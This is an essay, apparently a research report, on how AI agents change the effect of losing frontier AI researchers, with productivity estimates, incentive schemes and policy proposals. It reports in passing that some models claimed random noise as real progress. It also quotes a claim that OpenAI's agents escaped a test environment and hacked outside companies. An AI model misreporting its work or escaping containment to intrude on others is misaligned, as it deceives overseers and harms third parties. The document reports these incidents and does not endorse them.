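Agents also help in emergencies. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster but little information. Within about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic thinks the same work would normally take two or three days. A company with such agents depends less on the one employee who understands why a cluster keeps failing.

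OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, until June 2026, the agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI output a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. These figures don't measure how much of the agents' output was useful.

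Researchers also ask agents questions that they used to ask each other. Attendance fell at the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. In the studies of scientists' deaths, close collaborators were hurt the most, so a departure should do less harm where people rely on each other less. But colleagues who talk less know less about one another's projects, which makes it harder to take over a project when someone leaves.

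### What people still decide

At OpenAI, people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its AI agents write. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

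Anthropic draws the line in nearly the same place, and one of its experiments suggests how much agents can do on their side of it. It gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

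Anthropic also tested whether models could choose a better next step than its researchers. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course, and showed models only the work up to that point. A copy of Claude that was shown how each session ended judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was wrong, a colleague new to the session might also have done better more than half the time, so the rise over five months is more informative than the 64%.

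### How well agents choose experiments

*TasteVal*, the October 2026 test of research taste, compares people and models more fairly because both start from the same point and each get 40 hours on one chip. Claude Opus 4.8 does the coding for every "Researcher", human or AI, so a model can't win by coding better.

The eight tasks are secret, but the paper describes another task that wasn't used. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A small model then trains on the selection and is scored on how well it predicts text in each language, with all nine weighted equally. The raw pages include 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages. It must also decide how to filter out spam and cookie notices. After each experiment the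 Researcher sees a score on one set of texts, but the final result comes from another set that stays hidden.

The paper measures taste as a compute multiplier. If the best human expert took 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. When the two finish with different scores, the paper compares the time each took to reach the lower score. So if a model used all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had passed after 10, its multiplier is 0.25. Each model attempts each task six times, and the paper combines the results with a geometric mean, so a doubling on one task cancels a halving on another.

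Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results on different tasks often differed by orders of magnitude. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months after that.

The experts had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If they were typical of frontier researchers, the AI Futures Model's assumptions about how much taste varies imply that the best of the roughly three experts on each task would be about 1.4 times as good as the median researcher. Opus 5.5 would then be about 3.3 times as good as the median, roughly level with the best researcher in 400. This comparison applies only to choosing experiments on a small, well-defined problem.

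The paper acknowledges that its tasks are far from frontier research. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, everything runs on one chip, and someone else has already chosen a problem worth solving. Researchers at a frontier company often have to work out how to measure progress themselves, so for four tasks the paper also tested performance with the scoring method withheld. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had known the scoring method, so this comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, and with only four tasks the drop could be chance.

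The paper also used an AI model to sort 540 of the final submissions by originality. The model found no component that was new to the literature in those submissions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. They followed a known recipe in 20% of their submissions, combined known parts in 72% and altered a part in 8%. The test therefore can't show that experts are more inventive than agents. The result may only mean that people rarely invent a new method in 40 hours on one chip.

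Agents now find good answers much sooner than they did in 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of time taken, has improved much more slowly. It has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

### Why two agents are not worth two people

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern by adding agents to their picture of researchers picking ideas like apples from one tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly. Agents pick quickly but can reach only a share λ of the apples, those on the low branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

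λ*e*^(−*h* − *a*) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*h*)

where *h* is the money spent on people multiplied by the rate at which they find apples, and *a* is the same for agents. More spending on agents reduces only the low apples. However large *a* becomes, the high ones stay on the tree until a person picks them.

Suppose there are 100 apples, 40 of them low enough for an agent to reach, and each run of an agent picks 90% of the low apples it finds. The first run picks 36 and leaves four low ones, so a second run picks fewer than four. A second agent therefore adds little, whereas a second person picks nearly as many apples as the first. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could find as much on a given problem as a professional would in a week to a month. Once agents have found that much, the company needs people or a better model to make further progress.

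Cunningham and Shetty don't discuss what the model implies about departures. Suppose a company's researchers pick 50 of 100 apples in a year. If half of the researchers leave, the rest pick 29, a loss of 41%. Now suppose the company also has agents that clear all the low apples. It picks 70 apples that year with all its researchers and 58 with half of them, a loss of only 18%. But only high apples remain in the second year, so unless better agents arrive, the loss from having half the researchers returns to 41%. Agents therefore continue to make up for missing researchers only as long as each generation can reach higher apples than the one before.

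In 2026 new models came out every few months, so agents never ran out of easy improvements for long, but most of their contributions remained small. Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to the code for training a small language model. In two days it found about 20 that helped, which together brought an improvement of about 11%. Most of the changes were adjustments to existing settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two contributions from AI systems each saved about 1% of the training time. Muon, a training procedure that DeepSeek later adopted, was a human contribution to the same contest and saved 21%.

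### What agents find for a given sum of money

In July 2026 METR used the NanoGPT contest to measure the value of agents' work in money. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. A company should use the agent if its budget is smaller than this, and people if it is larger.

METR based its estimate of human performance on interviews with two prolific contributors, who said that making training 1% faster took around 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six agents the record-holding code from March 2026 and let them spend more than $10,000. Their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000, which means that at best an agent did as well as a person who worked for 20 hours and made training 1.2% faster.

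GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported random variation as progress, and their gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real improvements, about 70% of which seemed to meet the contest's standard for acceptance. METR's setup wasted a lot of money on experiments, which accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. But METR doubts that a cheaper setup would have raised the highest speed-up the agents reached.

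Opus 4.8 did much better in *TasteVal*, with a multiplier of 0.84, close to the best human expert's. This is possibly because *TasteVal*'s tasks were new, while other agents had already found some of the easy gains in NanoGPT. A frontier company's training code is more like NanoGPT, since some of its easy gains are already gone too. METR also tested agents only on their own, but companies mostly use them with people, which could work better than either alone.

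### How much more researchers get done

Technical workers report that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. METR surveyed 349 of them between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more value their work had was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. A researcher may now build a chart in ten minutes that once took a day, but the chart may not have been worth that much time. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

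Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how badly people judge such gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Experiments have given less encouraging results. In early 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reported a later trial in February, in which some of the same developers took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both results were compatible with no effect, but the true gain was probably larger than measured, because the developers and tasks that AI helped most tended to drop out of the trial.

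METR's Thomas Kwa instead used Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. He argues in a note that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every line of code needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could do only twice as much other work, and so use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that either code can partly replace other work or much of the new code is of little use. Some readers of the note on LessWrong suspected the latter.

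The effect of losing researchers also depends on how much a company's overall progress speeds up when its researchers become more productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic thought the gain would have to be about ten times larger to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that a fivefold gain in labour speed would be enough. If the relationship also holds in reverse, losing half of all research labour would slow progress by about 12% on Anthropic's figure and 26% on Redwood's.

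### METR's visit to Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

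If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2, or 60% of its present pace. By this estimate, losing its agents would slow Anthropic by 40%, about as much as the lower estimates of how far the field would slow if all algorithmic progress stopped. Losing its people could still slow Anthropic by more than 60%, just as a car stops if it loses either its engine or its driver.

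According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, most of the speed-up came from agents helping researchers. Agents could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the attention of the people directing the agents were already the limit, METR might have been expected to notice.

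Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and different ways of analysing the test scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

### Whether an absence matters less or more

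One researcher's absence hardly matters if agents can do nearly everything researchers do, because they can take over the work. But if agents can do only part of the job, people become the bottleneck for the rest, and a researcher who directs many agents can hold up far more work by being away.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has a model that covers both cases. Older models treat research as a single quantity, so enough first-year computing students could do better research than any star. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. People can do every task, and agents can do a share α. Let *L* be the number of people and *X* the agents' work, measured in researchers. If α is at least *X*/(*L* + *X*), people and agents are interchangeable, and research capacity is simply *L* + *X*. If α is lower, people concentrate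 on the tasks that agents can't do, and capacity is

*R* = [α^(1/σ)*X*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. With unlimited agents, *R* approaches *L*(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). This ceiling is proportional to the number of people, so a company with a tenth fewer people has a ceiling a tenth lower.

The table is based on OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday and on the assumption that an agent-workday is worth as much as a human workday on the tasks agents can do.

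| Share of tasks agents can do | Agent-workdays per human workday | Research capacity (no agents = 1) | Capacity lost if 10% of people leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Half | 3.1 | 3.2 | 6.9% |
| Half | 31 | 5.0 | 9.1% |
| Half | Unlimited | 5.9 | 10% |
| Nine tenths | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.4% |

Agents never make the percentage loss larger. But 10% of 5.9 is almost six times as much research as 10% of 1, so each hour of human attention produces far more with unlimited agents. Coelho's question is about a percentage of the current pace, so in this model agents should leave *n* unchanged or raise it. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need, and including it would make all the losses smaller.

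Losing a few researchers could slow a company more if only a small group directs its agents. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom choose what everyone else and all the agents work on, and only their capacity to choose limits how much research gets done. If ten of the 100 leave, the company loses 1% of its researchers but up to 10% of its research. The loss would be smaller if some of the other 900 could choose nearly as well but had never had the chance.

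The same reasoning applies to lost time. Anthropic suggests that choosing directions may be less than a tenth of the work, so people who hand over the rest can each direct much more work. If such a person is away when several agents need a decision, the agents may wait or spend hours on the wrong experiment. At 3.1 agent-hours for each human hour, the agents could lose several times as many hours as the person is away. They would lose far fewer if they had other useful work queued up.

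### How the balance changed during 2026

In the spring of 2026 there was little evidence that agents were speeding up AI research. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, but attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers had invented. In May METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of automated research, and found that the survey provided little evidence either way.

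By the autumn, agents could replace much more of a researcher's work. They ran for longer than people worked, debugged clusters and, in *TasteVal*, chose experiments more efficiently than the best experts. In its November review of Anthropic's next risk report, METR called it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

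Both companies still leave people to choose which problems to work on, and none of this evidence is about that choice. Agents have therefore probably made it easier to replace someone who mainly writes code or runs experiments on an assigned problem. The evidence weakly suggests that the people who choose problems have become harder to replace, since they now direct more work and agents can't yet do that job. Coelho's *n* researchers would include many of those people.

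METR has suggested an experiment that would help decide between the two views by comparing what people, agents, and people working with agents each achieve on the same problem with the same budget. If agents alone do about as well as people with agents, then agents can replace people for that kind of work. If people with agents do far better than either group alone, agents are multiplying human attention. The problem would have to be open-ended, because *TasteVal* has already shown that agents do well when somebody else has framed the question.

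Companies could also study what happens when a project's leader takes parental leave, since the timing of leave rarely depends on how the research is going. They could compare how much projects slow on teams that use many agents and on teams that use few. A smaller slowdown on the teams with many agents would suggest that the agents fill in for the leader, while a larger one would suggest that they depend on the leader's decisions. Teams that use many agents may have easier projects, so comparing each team with its own record from before 2025 would be better.

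## Attempts and proposals to draw researchers away from frontier work

Some researchers have quit frontier work altogether because they thought it was dangerous, though more have moved to another frontier company and continued it. Other people have proposed ways to draw more researchers away. The difficulty with most of these attempts is that the employer still wants the work done and can usually find someone else to do it.

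### Resignations on grounds of conscience

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic. In a post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Five days later the post had 169 million views (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about a million (Fortune, 2026).

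Coxon is unusual among these people because his job was to make models more capable. Leike and Sharma worked on safety, as did David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before he left (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). When safety staff like them leave, the company loses very little of the research that advances the frontier.

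Companies also replace departing staff quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a firm that tracks 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these staff for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year. At that rate, a company that lost a tenth of its research and engineering staff would replace that number in six weeks. At DeepMind's rate of 27% a year, it would take more than five months. These are minimum times, because experience takes longer to rebuild than headcount.

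Coxon's resignation had more effect on public debate than on Anthropic's staffing. Several colleagues endorsed what he had written but stayed at the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan to keep building AI. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a surge of public attention to AI risk, helped by heads of frontier companies who called for a slowdown. This attention might eventually affect the pace of frontier work, but eleven days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

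One of the colleagues who backed him was Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, but he still works there. So convincing researchers of the danger is evidently not enough to make them leave. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They had known about the risks when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they later lost trust in the companies and the people who ran them.

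Many researchers who stay believe that a worse company would otherwise develop advanced AI first. Coxon described this as the prevailing view at Anthropic. The staff of every company can believe that theirs is the most careful, but at most one company's staff can be right.

A common objection to resigning is that the most cautious people leave first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, said in 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who had focused on long-term risks had left (Nolan, 2025). Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried, and 50 of them quit. If the company fills the posts from a pool in which one person in ten is worried, its research continues at nearly the same speed, but only 55 of its researchers are worried and so inclined to object.

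The objection depends on worried employees being able to change what a company does. Kokotajlo tried to do this at OpenAI and found its leaders very good at listening to everyone, agreeing, and then doing nothing. People can also be useful after they leave. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, which aims to audit AI companies independently.

The public effect of a resignation depends on whether the person may talk about it. OpenAI's terms once allowed Kokotajlo to keep shares he had already earned only if he promised not to criticise the company. He refused, and kept the shares anyway. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff were contesting a lifetime ban on such criticism in November 2026, and that Google said it would ease the terms for new hires.

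### Pressure from staff who stay

Scarce employees can also use the threat of leaving to influence their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports several results. OpenAI's president dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees say they helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers, and it later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

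Staff were not the only influence on OpenAI's policy positions. A company spokesperson said these ultimately follow from how fast its technology is advancing, and executives were also reacting to a political backlash against AI. There are also limits to what the company tolerates from employees. The day before Curi's article appeared, it fired three of them for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

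The number of AI lab employees signing open letters has grown. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that in February 2026 more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter on military uses of AI. The Google signatories were fewer than one in a thousand of Alphabet's employees. A copy of the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* from 28 July lists 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total had reached 1,324 a few days later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

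Any effect on the pace of frontier progress is hard to find. Both companies paused some training in the summer of 2026, and Nolan attributes this partly to concern among staff. But Sam Altman said OpenAI paused because its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies (Axios). Staff have mostly won decisions that were easy for their employers, such as giving up a donation, which is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model.

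An investor argues in a Brookings piece that staff who stay can do more than those who leave. They help choose what to build, how to test it and whom to hire, and they can act faster than a legislature. The investor also concedes that probably no single employee can stop a release, because the leaders control the budget. Employees' influence depends heavily on how many of them want the same thing. When nearly the whole staff of OpenAI threatened to leave in November 2023, they got their chief executive back within five days. No comparable share of any company's staff has ever demanded a slower pace.

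*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge. Employees would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months, but only if at least *N* employees at every frontier company signed the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Nobody would have to stop first, so employees would not have to fear that a rival would carry on without them.

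*N* can be no higher than the number of signatures at the company with the fewest. If everyone who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by 28 July also made this promise, Meta's 62 would set the limit among the four companies. Once that condition was met, all 1,116 signatories at the four would stop at the same time, not just 62 from each. The companies therefore couldn't fill the gaps by hiring from each other. But signing a petition is a much smaller commitment than spending months away from work. The pledge is also meant to be international, and a single company where hardly anyone signed would prevent it from taking effect.

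### Paying researchers to do something else

*Pacing the Frontier* does not ask anyone to give up a salary. Giving one up is a real obstacle for many researchers, and *Convincing All Capability Researchers* discusses paying them, perhaps $1 million each, to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Most researchers at frontier companies already earn about that much. Matching the pay of a hundred of them would cost $100 million a year, and their old employers could spend the same amount, now saved, on replacements. The proposal mentions that the plan may backfire by intensifying the race.

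The existing paid routes into AI safety are mostly for beginners. According to *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, fellowships are the main way in, and an established professional would have to quit a job and take a massive pay cut to join one. Experienced people do sometimes move. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as its chief scientist. But Irving had worked on safety at both companies, and Brundage had worked on policy, so neither move slowed frontier progress much.

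A researcher who leaves frontier work may still contribute to it by accident. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, but it helped make ChatGPT a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

### Non-competes, garden leave and visas

Employers keep some researchers away from frontier work through non-competes and garden leave. Google DeepMind, for example, keeps some departing employees idle for months while still paying them. These restrictions have applied especially to people who worked on Gemini, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

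Non-competes remove skilled people from research more directly than any other measure here, since the researcher sits idle and the employer has lost them anyway. If every departing researcher had to wait before joining a competitor, a company with OpenAI's rate of turnover would lose 9–18% of its research time. The figure for the whole field must be far smaller, because only some leavers face such terms and California, where much of the industry works, doesn't enforce non-competes.

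The British government wants to end non-compete clauses. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister announced legislation to stop them from being a "drag on innovation" (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The month before, a start-up founded by former DeepMind employees had published an open letter against the clauses, signed by 20 founders (Sizov, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції*). Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects firms to use more garden leave instead. If they don't, the change would slightly speed up frontier research by letting idle researchers return to work.

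Immigration limits reach far more people, but they mostly change where those people work. In 2003 the annual cap on new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners, fell from 195,000 to 65,000. The economist Britta Glennon found that multinational companies responded by hiring more abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. Frontier companies could do the same, because several have research offices in London or Zurich. Someone who can't get a visa may also join a competitor at home. Most of the DeepSeek authors whose careers Zegart and Johnston could trace had never studied or worked outside China.

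A visa limit would slow frontier progress somewhat if the researchers it kept out ended up with fewer chips or weaker colleagues. It would also help whichever country they stayed in, so governments that want to slow AI for everyone have little reason to choose it.

### Hostility and interference

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, would like top AI researchers to stop their work, at least until safety work has advanced. But he opposes confronting them. If a critic accuses a researcher of hastening the apocalypse, Byrnes argues, the researcher will dismiss the next critic too, even one with better arguments. He recommends explaining the concerns patiently and in good faith, and treating researchers as future allies. He also opposes sabotage, partly because it would attract people an AI safety movement shouldn't want.

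Proposals to distract researchers on purpose are mostly jokes. A satirical post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes WAIT, short for "Wasting AI researchers' Time". It puts the chance of human extinction at 50%, on the grounds that there are only two possible outcomes, and concludes that the initiative would be millions of times as cost-effective as the best health charities. The post mocks people who trust such calculations. Even a careful estimate would have to account for colleagues who could continue a distracted researcher's work.

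Harassment, threats and violence against researchers are wrong, whatever anyone believes about the dangers of their work. They would also probably make the companies more secretive and less willing to listen, and discredit critics who rely on argument. Lesser kinds of interference, such as secretly wasting researchers' time, are objectionable because they deny researchers the choice they have when they decide to resign or accept a grant to study something else.

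### A rule for everyone

If a hundred researchers resign and their employers replace 90% of their work within the year, the field loses the work of ten people. If a law instead forbids the work those hundred people were doing, the field loses all of it, because nobody can legally take it over and the researchers can't continue it at a rival. A general rule also applies to both cautious and careless researchers, so it doesn't leave a company with a less worried staff. It also gives each company a reason to expect restraint from the others, and in Grace's game restraint was the better choice when a company expected that.

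Scher examines how governments could check compliance with such a rule. He starts from a draft international agreement that would restrict research as well as AI chips, since better algorithms could still drive progress if only chips were controlled. Which research to ban is left open. Organisations and individuals doing work close to the banned research would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. Frontier companies might have full-time auditors, like the inspectors the US nuclear regulator has stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could also read a company's code and experiment logs and report only likely violations, which would protect its trade secrets.

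Of the 28 mechanisms in the paper, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects. Unusual hiring or chip rentals might reveal such a project. Governments could reward informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, with 10–30% of the penalties it collects. That programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

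Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level because of the legal penalties, the stigma and the loss of investment. Scher calls this figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the rule. Output might fall by less than effort. If output is proportional to the square root of effort, a common assumption for the parallelization penalty, 1–10% of the effort would still produce 10–32% of the output. But researchers in hiding would probably achieve less than this, because they couldn't share results freely or use large clusters.

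Small experiments are a serious gap in any such rule. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. About half used less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, and no known method could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and larger tests are easier to detect.

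A rule in one country also wouldn't solve the replacement problem, because foreign companies would do the research instead. DeepSeek had a comparable model within a few months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model. An American ban on research that China didn't join would therefore lack most of the advantage a general rule has over resignations.

AI agents could weaken the rule further. As long as research needs human experts, a government has to track perhaps tens of thousands of people. Once agents can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model, and a promise from every researcher in the world wouldn't prevent it. Scher therefore wants an agreement to stop companies from developing such agents, or at least to stop the agents from spreading. OpenAI plans to have an automated researcher by March 2028, which leaves little time to negotiate an agreement.

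Monitoring tens of thousands of people would also be dangerous. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials might draw the boundaries of restricted research badly. A mathematician whose work has nothing to do with frontier AI could then have to submit papers for approval.

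## A worked estimate of the slowdown

This section estimates how much progress would slow if a hypothetical 10,000 researchers did all the world's frontier work and the best hundred left, or stayed but lost a tenth of their working time. The arithmetic is short, but most of the inputs are guesses, so the calculation is an illustration, useful mainly for showing which guesses matter.

Coelho suggested the size of the field in a later comment, asking whether it was reasonable to assume about 10,000 researchers whose contributions follow the 80/20 rule. Nobody has the data to answer that. The main alternative to the 80/20 rule is the lognormal distribution in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in which the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median research taste. Applying that ratio to a person's whole contribution is a further assumption.

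### If contributions add up

Suppose that total output is the sum of what each person produces. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. The best researcher in a thousand is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so one standard deviation, σ, is ln 3.7 / 3.09 = 0.423. The share of all output that comes from the people at the top is

1 − Φ(*z* − σ)

where *z* is how many standard deviations above the median the top group begins, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x*. The best hundred are the top 1%, which begins at *z* = 2.33. They produce 1 − Φ(1.90), or 2.9% of the total. It takes the best 3,400 people to produce half.

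Under the 80/20 rule, the top fraction *p* of researchers produces *p*^0.139 of the output, where the exponent is set so that the top fifth produces 80%. In a field of 10,000 researchers, the best hundred (*p* = 0.01) would produce 53% of the output, and the best 67 would produce half.

If the hundred left for a year and nobody replaced any of their work, algorithmic progress would therefore end the year 10 days behind in the first case and 193 days behind in the second. Losing a random hundred would set progress back less than four days in either case, since on average they produce 1% of the total.

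The 80/20 rule looks too extreme here. Taken literally, it gives the best researcher 28% of the field's output. Only one company can employ that person, so it should pull far ahead of the others. But the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were within two points of each other on Artificial Analysis' index at the end of October 2026. Such close scores are hard to reconcile with one person producing that much, though they don't rule the distribution out, because ideas leak between companies and chips matter too.

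The lognormal figure could be too low. But the best researcher in a thousand would have to be worth 25 median ones for the best hundred to produce a tenth of the output, and about 1,300 for them to produce half. Existing estimates of this ratio are much lower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a revision of the AI Futures forecasts, reports that one forecaster raised their estimate from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from a test of research taste. The other two use 4 and 4.35. Even at 4.35, the best hundred would produce only 3.2% of the total.

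### If the best choose for everyone

Adding up contributions leaves out the influence that senior people have on everyone else's work. Suppose instead that the whole field works on whatever its best people choose, so that progress is proportional to their taste. Someone at the 99.9th percentile, with a taste of 3.7, sets the direction. When the top hundred leave, someone at the 99th percentile takes over, with a taste of *e*^(2.33 × 0.423), or 2.7, and progress falls by about 28%.

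That is nearly ten times the loss in the first lognormal case, with the same spread of ability. But the result depends on comparing two single points on the curve. If all hundred set the direction together and the next hundred took over, average taste would fall from 3.1 to 2.5, and progress by 19%.

Both versions assume that successors have the same authority as the people they replace and know as much about the company's past experiments, which probably wouldn't be true in the first few months. On the other hand, no company really works only on what a few people choose, and a researcher with a good idea can often test it on a small scale without asking anyone.

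Comparing these losses with cuts in compute gives some sense of their size. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their usual speed. They lowered this to 40% for frontier researchers, whose work needs more compute. If speed is proportional to some power of compute, that power is log 0.4 / log 0.1, or about 0.4. Losing the best hundred researchers would then slow progress as much as losing 7% of experiment compute in the lognormal case where contributions add up, 56% if the best set the direction, and 85% under the 80/20 rule. A 7% loss is a minor shortage, but an 85% loss would be a disaster for any company, and it is hard to believe that a hundred people out of 10,000 matter that much.

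### Losing a tenth of their time

Suppose instead that the same hundred researchers stay but lose a tenth of their working time for a year. If output falls in proportion to time, the loss is a tenth of what it would be if they left. In the 80/20 case, that is 5.3% of a year's algorithmic progress, or 19 days.

If the best researchers set the direction and deputies at the 99th percentile make their decisions for a tenth of the year, the field loses a tenth of 28%, or 10 days. The loss would be smaller if the hundred kept the most important decisions and gave up other tasks, and larger if projects stopped while people waited for an answer.

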